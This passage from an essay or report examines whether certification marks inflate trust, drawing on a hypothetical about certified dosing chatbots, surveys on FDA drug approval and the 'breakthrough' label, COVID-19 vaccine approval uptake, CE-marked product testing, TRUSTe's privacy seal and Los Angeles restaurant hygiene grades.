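| Certificate, much better doses | 4 | 30% | 2.8 | 860 |
| Certificate, slightly better doses | 8 | 30% | 5.6 | 1,420 |
| Certificate for privacy, same doses | 10 | 30% | 7.0 | 1,700 |

In the second row, the defenders are right. Fewer people take a harmful dose, and users make 300 fewer calls. Skipping a check is also reasonable for each user, because the risk from an unchecked dose is now equivalent to the trouble of only 0.8 of a call. In the third row, that risk is equivalent to 1.6 calls, so users should have kept calling. They end up slightly worse off than before, even though the product has improved. If checking falls from 60% to 30%, errors must fall by at least 43% for fewer people to take harmful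 doses.

The sums are the same if the maker changes nothing and the certificate leads users to switch from a chatbot that makes 10 errors to one that makes 4. They change if the harm is greater. Once a harmful dose is worse than making 250 phone calls, as a serious overdose surely is, users should check even the best chatbot in the table. The table also leaves out the possibility that people who get used to not checking a certified chatbot will stop checking the others too, a spillover like the one Viscusi suspected with painkillers.

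### Where the two views part

Defenders and critics could both accept this arithmetic. They disagree about which row of the table shows what real marks would do, and the answer depends on four questions.

1. Do people read more into marks than they certify? The halo effect does no harm to a user who knows that a privacy certificate has nothing to do with doses. Researchers can find out by asking people what they think a mark means and comparing their answers with the rules for awarding it.

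2. Do marks separate good products from bad? Critics can point to TRUSTe, a website privacy seal that suffered from adverse selection. If marked products are no better than the rest, any extra reliance is a mistake, however well users understand the mark.

3. Do marks change reliance once people use the product? A user may forget about a label after the chatbot's first obvious blunder. The best evidence would come from experiments that record how often people follow a certified system and how closely they check it.

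4. Can the wording of a label correct the error? Stating the tested use and the error rate might help, but the lighters are a discouraging precedent, since the official term was "child-resistant" from the start and people still wrote "childproof".

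## What people think drug approval means

Old, well-known marks are the easiest to use for studying whether people read more into a mark than it certifies. Approval by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is one such mark, and researchers have asked the public, patients, doctors and pharmacists what they think it means. It is also a favourable case for those who want people to base their trust on institutions, because the FDA employs experts, examines the evidence before a drug goes on sale, and can keep the drug off the market. If people misread even this approval, a competent and powerful examiner is not enough to keep their reliance calibrated.

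### What approval requires

US law makes the FDA responsible for ensuring that new drugs are safe and effective. Hardly any effective drug is free of risk, so in practice the FDA approves a drug when its benefits outweigh its known risks, as CBS News' *Puzzling pills* explains. The benefits don't have to be large compared with those of drugs already on sale. Some risks emerge only after millions of people have taken a drug. Vioxx, an approved arthritis drug, had reached $2.4 billion in sales by 2003. Its maker later withdrew it because of its link to heart attacks and strokes.

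The strength of the evidence varies too. The FDA approves some drugs because they improve a surrogate outcome, a measurement such as cholesterol level or tumour size that researchers expect to predict whether patients will feel better or live longer. Its accelerated approval programme for serious conditions accepts a surrogate that is "reasonably likely" to predict such a benefit, and the maker must then confirm the benefit in later trials.

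Forrest, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) report in *Patient Perspectives on Approval Speed vs Evidentiary Certainty* that the FDA approved 24 drugs for 42 uses in breast cancer over two decades. Patients have lived longer in 41% of these uses, by a median of 2.8 months, and have had a better quality of life in 14%. Eight of the uses received accelerated approval, and two of those later lost it because nobody had confirmed a benefit.

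Approval means that experts thought a drug was worth its known risks, but many people think it means more than that.

### What the public believes

Two surveys found some large misunderstandings about what drug approval means. Lisa Schwartz and Steven Woloshin, doctors at the Dartmouth Institute, surveyed 2,944 US adults online in 2009. Medical Xpress' *U.S. public may not be aware of important uncertainties about drug benefits* summarises their results, which were published in 2011. The FDA later surveyed a nationally representative group of 1,744 adults, as Brennan reported in *FDA Survey Finds Americans Don't Really Understand Drug Approvals* (2019).

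| Mistaken belief | Share who held it | In fact | Survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| The FDA approves only "extremely effective" drugs | About 40% | The benefit can be modest | Schwartz and Woloshin |
| The FDA approves only drugs without serious side effects | 25% | Benefits have to outweigh known risks | Schwartz and Woloshin |
| An approved drug will cure the condition | 17.5% | Many drugs only relieve or slow a disease | FDA |
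| The FDA approves all over-the-counter drugs | 69.3% | Makers can sell many of them under general rules for their ingredients | FDA |
| The FDA approves dietary supplements | 24.9% | Makers can sell them without approval | FDA |
| The FDA approves adverts for prescription drugs | 31% | Companies can usually run them without approval | FDA |

People who think that approved drugs are always extremely effective exaggerate what the FDA found when it examined them, whereas people who think that the FDA approves supplements believe in an examination that never took place. Another 24.5% did not know whether it approves supplements, so only about half of the public knew that it does not. Supplement bottles carry no approval mark, so people who think the FDA approves supplements probably assume that anything sold in a pharmacy has passed the same checks. The man with seven medicines might add a herbal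 sleeping remedy on that assumption, although its maker never had to show the FDA that it was safe to take with them.

The most common error in the FDA's survey was about how many patients a drug helps. Only 25.1% of respondents understood that an approved drug may not help most people who use it. A drug that prevents a heart attack in 2 of every 100 people who take it and has mild side effects may well deserve approval, even though the other 98 get no benefit. A patient who assumes from its approval that it will probably help them is mistaken.

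People also get a good deal right. More than half of the respondents in the FDA's survey knew that the agency approves prescription drugs when the benefits outweigh the risks, which is the core of the standard. About 57% knew that approved drugs may cause harm. In the Schwartz and Woloshin survey, most people rejected the idea that approved drugs have to be extremely effective. That survey may overstate how many people firmly hold false beliefs, because it used true/false questions. Someone who guesses is wrong half the time, so a 25% error rate could mean that a quarter of the public holds a false belief or that half of it is guessing.

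The FDA's researchers worried about the 43% who did not know that approved drugs may cause harm, because some side effects mean that a patient should stop the drug or change the dose. Regulators also depend on reports from patients and doctors to discover side effects that the original trials were too small to reveal. If patients trust approval too much to suspect that an approved drug caused a new symptom, the regulator learns less about the drug, and its approval becomes a less reliable guide for later patients.

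Interviews can show how people reason about approval, which surveys with fixed answers can't. Forrest and colleagues interviewed 30 American women with breast cancer, 13 of whom had metastatic disease. Almost all knew that the FDA approves cancer drugs, but few knew that it has different approval routes. Many described approval accurately, saying for example that it means a drug's benefits outweigh its risks. Others believed that an approved drug works for most patients or works better than the usual treatment, and one expected it to have fewer side effects than the cancer drugs already on the market.

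Some of the women were sceptical. One did not believe a drug was right for her just because it was approved, and several described treatment as trial and error. The women dealt with uncertainty largely by trusting their doctors. One said of her doctor's confidence in a drug, "I will be confident, because that's your wheelhouse." These patients may well be better informed than the average patient, because they had more reason than most people to learn about drugs and the researchers recruited them through support organisations.

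### What doctors and pharmacists know

Relying on a doctor in this way is sensible if the doctor knows what the approval covers. Doctors rely on approval themselves. *Physician-Patient Communication about Novel Drugs and High-Risk Medical Devices* (Dhruva, Kesselheim and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 509 US internists, cardiologists and oncologists. 76% said FDA approval influenced their decision to use a new drug or device "a lot", and 88% said the same of published trial data.

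Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues tested doctors' knowledge of drug approval in a survey published in 2016, which Deak describes in *What do doctors know about FDA drug approval standards*. They asked three questions of 692 specialists and internists, 60% of those they contacted. The questions were whether approval typically means that a drug is as effective as others for the same condition (it doesn't) or that its benefits outweigh its harms (it does), and what kind of result a drug needs to be approved. Most of the doctors (73%) got at most one answer right.

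Herink, Johnston and colleagues (2022), in *Pharmacists' Knowledge and Perceptions of FDA Approval Standards*, asked 226 pharmacists the same questions. Of these pharmacists, 58% got at least two right, compared with 27% of the doctors, and about 91% knew that the benefits of an approved drug should outweigh its harms. But only 9.6% of the invited pharmacists took part, and those who answer a survey about drug approval probably know more about it than those who ignore it.

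The question about results makes both groups look worse than they are. The expected answer was that a drug needs neither a statistically significant result (one that chance is unlikely to explain) nor a clinically significant one (large enough to matter to patients) for approval, and 83% of the pharmacists got it wrong. Thinking that the FDA always requires statistical significance is a rather technical mistake. A more serious one, made by 59% of the pharmacists, was thinking that a drug needs a clinically significant result, either alone or along with a statistically significant one. They were wrong about what patients most want to know, which is whether the drug will make a noticeable difference.

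Doctors also pass on only part of what they know. Dhruva and colleagues asked half of their sample what they usually tell patients and the other half what the average doctor in their specialty tells them. When a drug's approval rested on a surrogate outcome, 50% of the first group said they usually told the patient, but only 32% of the second group thought the average doctor did. The lower figure may be closer to the truth, since people tend to describe their own behavior favorably. Most doctors (86%) said they told patients that it takes time to establish a new drug's safety. But 70% also said they told patients that new drugs are usually better than older ones, which approval does not require.

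A patient who trusts a doctor who trusts the FDA is well placed to learn that a drug is worth considering, but less well placed to learn how strong the evidence is. That information can be lost between the FDA and the doctor, or between the doctor and the patient.

### The effect of the word "breakthrough"

In 2012 Congress created the "breakthrough therapy" designation to speed up the development of drugs for serious conditions. A drug qualifies if preliminary evidence suggests that it may be a substantial improvement on existing treatments. Its maker then gets more advice from senior FDA staff and can get a faster review. The FDA gives the designation to drugs that might succeed, although "breakthrough" ordinarily means something that already has.

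Tamar Krishnamurti and colleagues tested the effect of the word "breakthrough" in 2015. AJMC, the website of *The American Journal of Managed Care*, reports that they recruited 597 Americans online and randomly assigned each to read one of five descriptions of a drug for advanced lung cancer. They adapted the text from a real FDA announcement about a drug that had won conditional approval because it shrank tumours. One group read only the facts, including that the drug had met the criteria for the designation. Other groups read the same facts with the word "breakthrough" or "promising" added.

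Of those who read only the facts, 11% rated the drug "very" or "completely" effective, compared with 23% of those who also read the word "promising" and 25% of those who also read "breakthrough". The words also affected how people judged the evidence. Among those who read only the facts, 43% called it strong or extremely strong, compared with 59% in the "promising" group and 63% in the "breakthrough" group.

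This is some of the clearest evidence that an official term can inflate trust. The drug and the facts were the same for everyone, so the higher ratings did not reflect any difference in how well the drug worked. The groups were small, at roughly 120 people each. Participants were 36 years old on average, and most were presumably not choosing a cancer treatment for themselves. Even with the word added, three-quarters did not rate the drug as very or completely effective.

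Participants also chose between two drugs for a potentially deadly condition, one called a "breakthrough" and the other described by the criteria for that designation. The two descriptions could fit the same drug, yet 92% chose the "breakthrough". Given a similar choice, 94% of the doctors in the 2016 survey and 88.5% of the pharmacists did the same. However, in the version for doctors, the plain description included the fact that the drug had not been shown to improve survival or symptoms, and the "breakthrough" option did not mention this. Anyone who did not know the definition had good reason to prefer the drug without the stated flaw.

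But about two-thirds of the pharmacists correctly answered that the designation requires only preliminary evidence. So few chose the other drug that more than half of all the pharmacists must have known this and still picked the "breakthrough" drug. Knowing the rule for awarding the designation, at least well enough to answer a quiz question, evidently did not stop them from being drawn to its name.

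### What a sentence of explanation changes

If people misread approval because nobody has told them what it leaves out, a short explanation should help. Schwartz and Woloshin tested this in the same 2011 study, which was a randomised trial as well as a survey. Participants chose between two imaginary free cholesterol drugs, one known to reduce heart attacks and the other known only to lower cholesterol. Some participants also read a caution that it was "not known whether it will help patients feel better or live longer".

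A second choice involved two heartburn drugs that worked equally well and were also free. The FDA had approved one in 2001 and the other in 2009. The caution here was that rare but serious side effects may emerge once more people have used a new drug. In each case, a third group read the caution along with direct advice, such as to ask for a drug with a longer track record.

| Share of participants who | No explanation | Explanation | Explanation and advice |
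|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the cholesterol drug known to reduce heart attacks | 59% | 71% | 71% |
| Would ask for that drug if their doctor recommended the other | 49% | 58% | 61% |
| Chose the older heartburn drug | 34% | 53% | 53% |
| Thought the older heartburn drug was safer | 31% | 45% | 46% |

In the cholesterol example, the explanation reduced the share who chose the less proven drug from 41% to 29%, and in the heartburn example from 66% to 47%. Adding advice made almost no further difference, so people could evidently draw the practical conclusion themselves once they had the missing fact. But many did not, and the explanation corrected only about three in ten of the poorer choices in each example. Schwartz and Woloshin have also promoted a fuller "drug facts box" that gives a drug's benefits and side effects.

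Explanation had a more limited effect in the trial of the word "breakthrough". When participants read the word with an explanation of what it meant, fewer of them wrongly believed that the drug had been proven to save lives. This usefully corrected one false belief, but AJMC does not report that the explanation removed the generally favorable impression that the word gave of the drug.

Cherla's *Communication of information about new cancer drugs* describes a more recent experiment with a harder choice. In May 2025, 1,105 US adults imagined being a 38-year-old woman with lung cancer who had already tried two treatments. Only 10% of people in her situation are alive after five years. In the scenario, her doctor told her about a newly approved drug, and participants saw a table of its main benefits and risks. At this point 67.4% said they would be likely to take it. Each participant then read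 one sentence about a gap in the evidence, and the share fell to 57.3%. The largest drop, from 67.9% to 53.3%, was among those who read that the drug was only known to shrink tumours.

The design makes it hard to tell how much of the fall the information itself caused. Every participant read a discouraging sentence and was then asked the same question again, which may have led them to think they should reconsider. No group answered twice without reading anything new.

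It is also unclear whether the change was an improvement. In the 2011 trial one drug was the safer choice by design, so choosing it more often counts as better calibration. But a woman with few options left might reasonably take an unproven drug, and the patients Forrest and colleagues interviewed were most willing to accept uncertainty in that situation. Only 37% of Cherla's participants had initially been certain that the drug would work, so many of those willing to take it already saw it as a gamble. The experiment does show that approval and a table of results had left out something people considered relevant, since about 91% wanted to hear about such uncertainties every time.

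A short explanation can also fail, or make people too wary. In Europe, a black triangle and a brief message identify medicines that regulators are monitoring especially closely, often because they are new. *What are the patients' and health care professionals' understanding and behaviors* reports a survey in which 2,918 people said what they thought the message meant. Only 36% answered correctly, and 25% gave no answer. Another 20% misunderstood it, some of them thinking that the drug was toxic. Among patients, 29% answered correctly, compared with 45% of pharmacists. Official signs can therefore lead people to trust a product too little as well as too much, for example if someone stops taking a useful medicine because of the triangle.

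### When approval came for a COVID-19 vaccine

Almost all of this evidence comes from quiz answers and hypothetical choices. The COVID-19 vaccines offer a rare chance to see how approval affected real behaviour. Americans had been taking the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine for months under an emergency use authorisation, a faster permission that falls short of full approval. The FDA fully approved it on 23 August 2021. The vaccine itself did not change, so a sudden change in uptake could be a response to its new official status.

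Beforehand, many people said approval would matter. In June, KFF (2021) found that 31% of unvaccinated adults said they would be more likely to get a vaccine if the FDA fully approved one. Among those who wanted to "wait and see", the figure was 49%, according to KFF's news release. The de Beaumont Foundation, a public health charity, commissioned a poll in the final days before the decision. In it, 35% of unvaccinated adults said full approval would settle most or all of their concerns about safety and effectiveness. But when they had to choose between two statements, 61% called approval simply a bureaucratic step.

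KFF suspected that people were using the question to express a general worry about safety. Only 32% of all adults knew that the vaccines had just an emergency authorisation. Another 21% thought they were already fully approved, and 45% were unsure. Many people who said that approval would sway them can't literally have been waiting for it, because they didn't know the vaccines lacked it. But those who did know were no more likely than the rest to say that approval would make them more likely to get vaccinated, with 32% saying so.

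Far fewer people appear to have acted on the approval than the polls had suggested. Scherer, Parker and Gidengil studied this in *COVID-19 Vaccine Uptake and Intentions Following US Food and Drug Administration Approval* (2022), using an online poll they ran between 24 August and 9 September. Only 19 people reported getting a first dose since the approval, while 468 were still hesitant or firmly opposed (Contemporary Pediatrics, *Did FDA approval impact COVID-19 vaccine acceptance?*). Scherer and colleagues suggest that some people had earlier given an answer that sounded reasonable, or had "moved the goal post" once the FDA met their demand.

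Gallup polling reported in *More in U.S. Vaccinated After Delta Surge, FDA Decision* (2021) fits the second explanation, at least partly. Gallup asked people who did not plan to be vaccinated for their main reason. Between August and September, the share of all adults who were waiting for approval or for confirmation that the vaccines were safe fell from 5% to 1%. The total share who did not plan to be vaccinated fell only from 23% to 20%, though other pressures were also pushing people to get vaccinated that month. Some of those who had been waiting for the FDA may therefore have found another reason to refuse.

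In September, KFF (2021) asked people vaccinated since June why they had got the vaccine. Approval was a major reason for 15% and the main reason for 2%, while 39% said the rise in cases from the Delta variant was a major reason. The figure for approval is probably too low, because KFF asked only people vaccinated in August or September about approval but reported the result as a share of everyone vaccinated since June. If half of that group were vaccinated in those two months, 15% of the whole group would be 30% of the people asked about approval.

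The records of doses given are hard to interpret. Bailey and Wilson (2022), in *Vaccine Uptake in the US After Full Food and Drug Administration Approval*, used the previous American trend and vaccinations in Britain to estimate what would have happened without approval. In the two and a half weeks after approval, total doses were 36% above the estimate. Doses that completed a course were 77% above it, but first doses were 16% below. Bailey told USA Today that approval "seems to change some people's behavior" (*Some hoped FDA approval of Pfizer's COVID vaccine would convince*, 2022).

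That may be so, but the rise in completed courses has another likely explanation. Pfizer's second dose was due three weeks after the first, so many people who completed their course in late August or early September had started it before the approval. *More Americans getting vaccinated following full FDA approval of Pfizer COVID vaccine* notes that more people had begun getting vaccinated in July. Second doses were therefore already set to rise, and a model that projected earlier trends could have missed this.

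The estimate for first doses is uncertain too. An ABC News analysis found that first doses rose by 17% in the week after approval, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *1st dose vaccinations up 17% since Pfizer's full FDA approval*. Both findings can be true, because ABC compared the new rate with the previous one, while Bailey and Wilson compared it with a forecast that was higher than the new rate.

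Comparing Pfizer's vaccine with Moderna's avoids some of these problems, because Moderna's faced the same Delta wave but still had only an emergency authorisation. A government analysis, which Cohen reports in *Full FDA approval of Pfizer's Covid-19 vaccine had only a modest impact*, found that daily Pfizer doses rose by 16% between 23 August and 3 September, from 575,000 to 668,000, while Moderna doses rose by 5%. If Pfizer doses had also risen by 5%, there would have been about 64,000 fewer a day by 3 September. Some of the difference could come from people who would otherwise have taken Moderna, and doses of both vaccines began to decline after 4 September. Approval probably had a small, brief effect on behaviour.

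An approval mark on an ordinary, unfamiliar product could have a much larger effect on people with no strong views about it than approval had on vaccination. By June, 65% of adults had already had at least one dose, and those who trusted the FDA were presumably over-represented among them, so approval had to persuade the people least inclined to listen. In KFF's June poll, 38% of unvaccinated adults gave distrust of the government as a major reason for not getting the vaccine, and a government agency's verdict is unlikely to reassure them. Many of the others thought the vaccine had already been approved, so the announcement was not news to them.

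Approval also changed some people's behaviour regardless of what they thought it meant. Becker's Hospital Review notes that it led more employers and businesses to require vaccination. The share of workers whose employer required it rose from 9% in June to 19% in September, according to KFF, though some of those rules came before the approval. A week after the FDA's decision, Axios (2021) reported a poll in which 33% of unvaccinated people said approval would make them likely to get vaccinated, while 43% said a requirement from their boss would. Employees can get vaccinated to keep their jobs without having any opinion about the FDA. Whether they are well protected depends on how good the FDA's examination was and on whether their employer understood what it covered.

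## What people read into safety marks, and how far the marks deserve it

People may overrate the FDA's approval of a drug, but that approval does rest on a real examination. Many familiar marks rest on much less. The CE mark on a toaster usually means that its manufacturer has declared that it meets EU legal requirements, and for years a website could get a well-known privacy seal largely by describing its own practices. Tests of toasters and websites show how far such marks deserve people's trust.

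### What the letters CE certify

Makers of toys, electrical goods, bicycle helmets and many other products have to put the CE mark on them before selling them in the European Union. The mark is the maker's statement that the product meets EU rules on matters such as health and safety. For most products, the maker does the assessment itself, signs a declaration, keeps technical documents in case an inspector asks for them, and adds the mark. Some riskier goods, including many medical devices, need an assessment by an outside body, whose four-digit number may then appear beside the mark. The EU's AI law also requires the CE mark on high-risk AI systems.

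Most Europeans recognise the CE mark, but most do not know what it means. For Eurobarometer's *Consumer Empowerment* (2011), interviewers showed people five logos without their names and asked them to choose each one's meaning from a list of ten. The CE mark was the most familiar, with 66% recognising it, but only 25% correctly answered that the product complies with European legislation. More people (33%) thought it meant "made in the EU", and 29% did not know.

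Having seen the CE mark before helped people understand it only a little. Among people familiar with it, 34% gave the right meaning and 41% chose "made in the EU". Most of those unfamiliar with it (64%) said they didn't know what it meant. People can learn what a logo means: 63% understood a symbol warning that misuse of a product could damage their health, though it was only about as familiar as the CE mark. A warning may be easier to learn because it matters to users, whereas the CE mark matters mainly to inspectors.

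The survey did not ask who people thought had checked the product, so even the 25% who answered correctly may have believed that a public laboratory had tested it. The consumer organisations ANEC and BEUC wrote in *Dangerous consumer products with CE marking* (2017), a letter to the European Commission, that many people confuse the mark with an independent testing mark or think that the EU has approved the product. That is plausible, but the published results of the Eurobarometer survey they cite mainly show another mistake the letter mentions, the belief that the product comes from the EU. Only 13% of respondents chose any other wrong meaning.

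ANEC and BEUC want makers to take the mark off products and packaging and put it in the technical file, where inspectors would still see it. They argue that it misleads consumers and "was never meant for them". The mark is little help in choosing between two toasters, because the law requires it on both, and seeing it should hardly change a shopper's opinion of either. A missing mark would be a reason for suspicion, but a dishonest seller can easily print one.

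### How CE-marked goods perform

The Netherlands Court of Audit reported in *Unravel the system behind CE marking* (2017) that shoppers cannot assume toy cars, contact lenses or bicycle helmets are safe because they carry the CE mark. It found that an average of 800 products covered by the CE system had to be taken off the European market each year because they were unsafe or unhealthy. This figure doesn't measure how common such products are, because it leaves out how many products were on sale, and it could also rise because inspectors were working harder.

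In 2022 tests for a study by the TIC Council, the trade association of testing, inspection and certification companies, 85 of 120 electrical products with the CE mark (71%) did not meet the safety standards, and 28 (23%) had faults that could injure someone or damage property. Intertek, a member of the association, describes the study in *15% increase in unsafe CE-marked products on the EU market since 2017* (2023). The study was separate from a joint testing programme that EU authorities ran the same year, though the two are easy to confuse. The European Commission's *Final Report* on that programme covers other goods, such as pushchairs, magnetic toys and travel adaptors.

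TIC Council members chose the products at random from shop shelves in seven EU countries and included both famous and unknown brands, according to Nemko's *Product Compliance in Europe* (2023), an account by another testing company. They left out anything with an outside certifier's mark, so the failure rate applies only to goods that makers had checked themselves. The selection may have been informal. Intertek's Fredrik Wennersten describes going into four shops in northern Stockholm and buying 20 chargers, heaters, toasters and irons. A buyer choosing this way could favour cheap models without meaning to.

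The TIC Council's members also earn their income from outside testing. BMTA's *Consumer Goods in the EU* quotes the council's director general offering "the expertise and knowledge of our members" to improve safety. An independent laboratory did the testing, which guards against biased measurements but not against bias in choosing which products to buy. Since the study included no goods with an outside certifier's mark, it can't show that outside certification would have prevented the faults. Intertek's headline about a 15% increase is also misleading. The share of products with any fault rose by 15 percentage points from the previous study, while the share with dangerous faults rose from 17% to 23%. With only 120 products, chance could easily account for that six-point difference.

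Official tests have found fewer failures, at least for some goods. The European Commission's *Electric toys*, a summary of tests from 2021, reports that 25% of the toys failed to meet the requirements, although 52% failed separate checks on warnings, markings and instructions. Its *CASP2021 Final Report*, on the programme that included these tests, notes that authorities usually choose samples according to risk, which should turn up more bad products than random sampling would. Even so, the toys did much better than the TIC Council's appliances. The products and tests were too different for either figure to represent the whole market. Britain's product safety regulator, OPSS, also noted "a general absence of good-quality national data" in its *Product safety baseline compliance research*.

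Consumer groups have found high failure rates among goods from online marketplaces. Agence Europe's *66% of goods purchased on online platforms and tested by BEUC* describes a test of 250 products from sites such as Amazon, AliExpress and Wish. In 2025 the German testing organisation Stiftung Warentest and partner groups bought 162 necklaces, USB chargers and baby toys through Temu and Shein. DW reported that 110 did not meet EU standards and that about a quarter of the 162 were potentially dangerous. Eunews reported 112 failures, including 52 of the 54 chargers. These tests are better evidence about the marketplaces than about the mark, because some of the products may not have carried it.

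Temu's *Statement to Danish Consumer Council* (2025) describes how a marketplace can rely on a safety mark instead of checking the product. In July 2025 a customer complained that a product had no CE mark. Temu said the seller's packaging photos "displayed a valid CE mark", but photos can't show whether a product deserves the mark. Another customer complained that a plug's pin bent after several drops, and Temu concluded from the seller's certificate and test report that the plug complied. Temu reviewed the products further after the consumer groups sent it technical information.

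ECC Finland's *Consumer Scoreboard 2025* (2025) reports that 68% of consumers trust the safety of the products they buy. The evidence above doesn't prove that Europeans trust ordinary goods too much, because a toaster can fail a safety standard and still work for ten years without hurting anyone. The survey also doesn't show whether people's trust comes from the mark, the shop, the brand or their experience with the products.

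Current plans for reform focus on enforcement. BEUC's demands in *Towards the EU Product Act* (2026) include making online marketplaces liable and strengthening market surveillance. A few months later, Euronews' *EU Commission eyes import overhaul to crack down on illegal products* (2026) described a draft law that would make marketplaces liable, introduce a surveillance fee and centralise enforcement.

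### A seal that bad websites wanted

A voluntary mark can suffer from adverse selection, where makers of bad products are keener to get it than makers of good ones. The CE mark on a toaster avoids this because it is compulsory. The best-known example of adverse selection is the web privacy seal of TRUSTe, an American certification organisation, which companies such as Microsoft and eBay displayed. To get the seal, a site paid up to $7,999 a year, certified its own practices, disclosed how it collected and used personal data, and agreed to take part in a complaints procedure. The rules did not limit how much email a site could send or what software it could offer.

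Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, argues that users nevertheless took such seals as a sign of good business practices generally. He infers this from the hundreds of firms that kept paying for TRUSTe's seal, one firm's claim that the seal increased registrations, and earlier research finding that online shops with seals could charge higher prices without losing customers. None of this shows what users thought the seal covered. TRUSTe's terms forbade users to rely on its certifications.

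Edelman checked whether the certified sites deserved trust by comparing TRUSTe's membership list with data from SiteAdvisor, a company that tested websites automatically. SiteAdvisor entered a new email address in each web form and counted the messages that came back. It installed the programs it found on separate virtual computers and scanned them for spyware. It also checked sites for scams and links to other bad sites. Edelman counted a site as untrustworthy if it failed these tests. His sample was about half a million of the web's most popular sites, from a list by a large American internet provider.

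| Sites in the sample | Number | Untrustworthy | Share untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| With TRUSTe's seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without TRUSTe's seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With BBBOnLine's privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |
| Without BBBOnLine's privacy seal | 529,094 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

Sites with TRUSTe's seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. The difference remained when Edelman allowed for popularity and for whether a site's address ended in .com or .org. The seal might merely have attracted complicated sites, which have more ways to fail an automated test, so he also looked only at sites with downloads or email sign-up forms. The gap among those was smaller but still statistically significant.

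The seal had not always been a bad sign. In January 1998 TRUSTe had 28 members, none of which failed SiteAdvisor's later tests. By January 2006 it had 1,554, of which 3.4% failed. (This is lower than 5.4% because it includes members outside the list of popular sites.) Edelman suggests that respectable early members gave the seal a good name, which worse sites could exploit until users noticed the change. However, he had no records of how sites behaved in the 1990s, so he had to assume that sites that were good or bad in 2006 had always been so.

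### TRUSTe's reply

In a blog response to an earlier version of the study, TRUSTe (2006) called its process rigorous because 12% of applicants did not earn certification and every certified site had to change something first. It also objected to judging sites by their SiteAdvisor ratings, arguing that SiteAdvisor was not an authority on privacy and sometimes wrongly rated sites as untrustworthy. TRUSTe conceded that it made the opposite error itself, certifying sites that were not trustworthy.

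The objection to Edelman's measure is partly fair. A site could disclose that it would share people's addresses, then send them large amounts of junk mail without breaking TRUSTe's rules. Edelman also disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. But he cites a study by Robert LaRose and Nora Rifon that did measure privacy. They scored 200 sites by hand and found that certified sites' privacy policies allowed more invasive data collection than those of uncertified sites. Users who took the seal as a promise about spam or spyware also misunderstood what it covered, however strictly TRUSTe applied its rules.

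TRUSTe then responded about four sites that Edelman had named as certified. It said that two were no longer members, and that a third had never held the seal but was listed because of a database error. The fourth, which made tracking software, would have to submit that software to a new programme. Edelman replied in *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* that MaxMoolah, one of the former members, had kept its certification for at least 13 months. In SiteAdvisor's tests, an email address given to MaxMoolah received 485 emails a week. At least some of the sites listed by mistake had been on the list for 17 months or longer.

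Edelman and TRUSTe also disagreed about enforcement. Edelman counted 3,416 complaints to TRUSTe since January 2003 and found that, according to its published conclusions, TRUSTe had never required a member to change anything as a result. TRUSTe replied that complaints had led to severe sanctions, including publicly expelling Gratis Internet before New York's attorney general sued the company. Edelman notes that TRUSTe had cleared Gratis in 2004, and that the lawsuit revealed the sale of 7.2 million users' personal details. Edelman's criticism gained support in 2014, when TRUSTe settled US Federal Trade Commission charges that it had skipped promised yearly rechecks in more than 1,000 cases.

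TRUSTe's 12% rejection rate is compatible with strong adverse selection. Suppose its review passed 90% of good applicants and 60% of bad ones. To certify the 874 good and 50 bad members in Edelman's sample, it would have needed about 971 good applicants and 83 bad ones, and would have rejected 12% of all applicants. Bad sites would then have been 3.4 times as likely as good ones to apply. If the review had passed good and bad sites equally often, bad sites would have been only 2.2 times as likely to apply. A better review would therefore imply that bad sites were even more likely to apply, relative to good ones, unless some sites became worse after TRUSTe certified them.

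### What a user should have concluded from the seal

In Edelman's sample, 97.5% of sites were trustworthy by SiteAdvisor's standards. About 0.38% of the untrustworthy sites had TRUSTe's seal, compared with 0.17% of the trustworthy ones. Seeing the seal on a randomly chosen site should therefore have lowered a user's confidence that the site was trustworthy from 97.5% to 94.6%. If the seal instead raised it to 99%, the user would have expected 10 untrustworthy sites in every 1,000 with the seal, when the actual rate was 54.

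Users had reason to be a little more careful when they saw the seal, so taking less care because of it was a mistake. Suppose that a throwaway email address takes some trouble to set up but protects the user completely from a bad site. On a site without the seal, the address is worth setting up if the harm it prevents would be at least 40 times as bad as the trouble. On a site with the seal, the harm would need to be only about 18 times as bad.

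Most certified sites were still fine, and a user with good reason to trust eBay did not need to trust it less because of its seal. A missing seal meant almost nothing, because fewer than 2 in 1,000 of the sites had one.

### A stricter seal with few takers

BBBOnLine, a rival run by the Better Business Bureau, also charged the sites it certified, up to $7,000 a year. But it examined them more closely. A site had to belong to a local branch of the bureau, have a satisfactory record of handling complaints, and follow about three dozen privacy rules.

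Only 3 of the 287 BBBOnLine member sites in the sample were untrustworthy. About 7 would be expected if they were no better than other sites, but the difference was not statistically significant. For sites with downloads or sign-up forms, Edelman's text contradicts his table on whether BBBOnLine members did better or worse than others.

BBBOnLine, the stricter seal, also had trouble growing. It reported only 631 certificates, had a backlog of applications, and later closed the programme to new applicants. Edelman thought it probably closed because so few sites took part. A certifier paid by the sites it certifies has a short-run incentive to be lenient, because it earns a fee only when it accepts a site. BBBOnLine seems to have resisted this incentive and stayed small as a result.

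### Grades in restaurant windows

A public authority can avoid both problems by checking everyone and making the bad results visible. In 1998 Los Angeles County introduced cards for restaurant windows showing the result of the latest hygiene inspection by county inspectors. A score of at least 90 out of 100 earned an A, 80 to 89 a B, and 70 to 79 a C. In much of the county, restaurants had to post the card even if the grade was bad.

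Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie found in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003) that restaurants' inspection scores rose after hygiene grade cards appeared, and that diners began to respond to hygiene. Where posting was compulsory, revenue rose about 6% at restaurants with an A and fell about 1% at those with a C. The cards gave customers information that had previously been kept in the county's files, and gave restaurants a reason to clean their kitchens.

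Jin and Leslie also estimated that the cards cut hospital admissions for food-borne illness by 20%, but this result has not held up. Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader (2019) pointed out in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* that a huge salmonella outbreak had struck Southern California before the county introduced the cards. Illness then also fell in neighbouring counties, which had not changed their grading. The evidence that customers and restaurants responded to the grades is therefore stronger than the evidence that the grades reduced illness.

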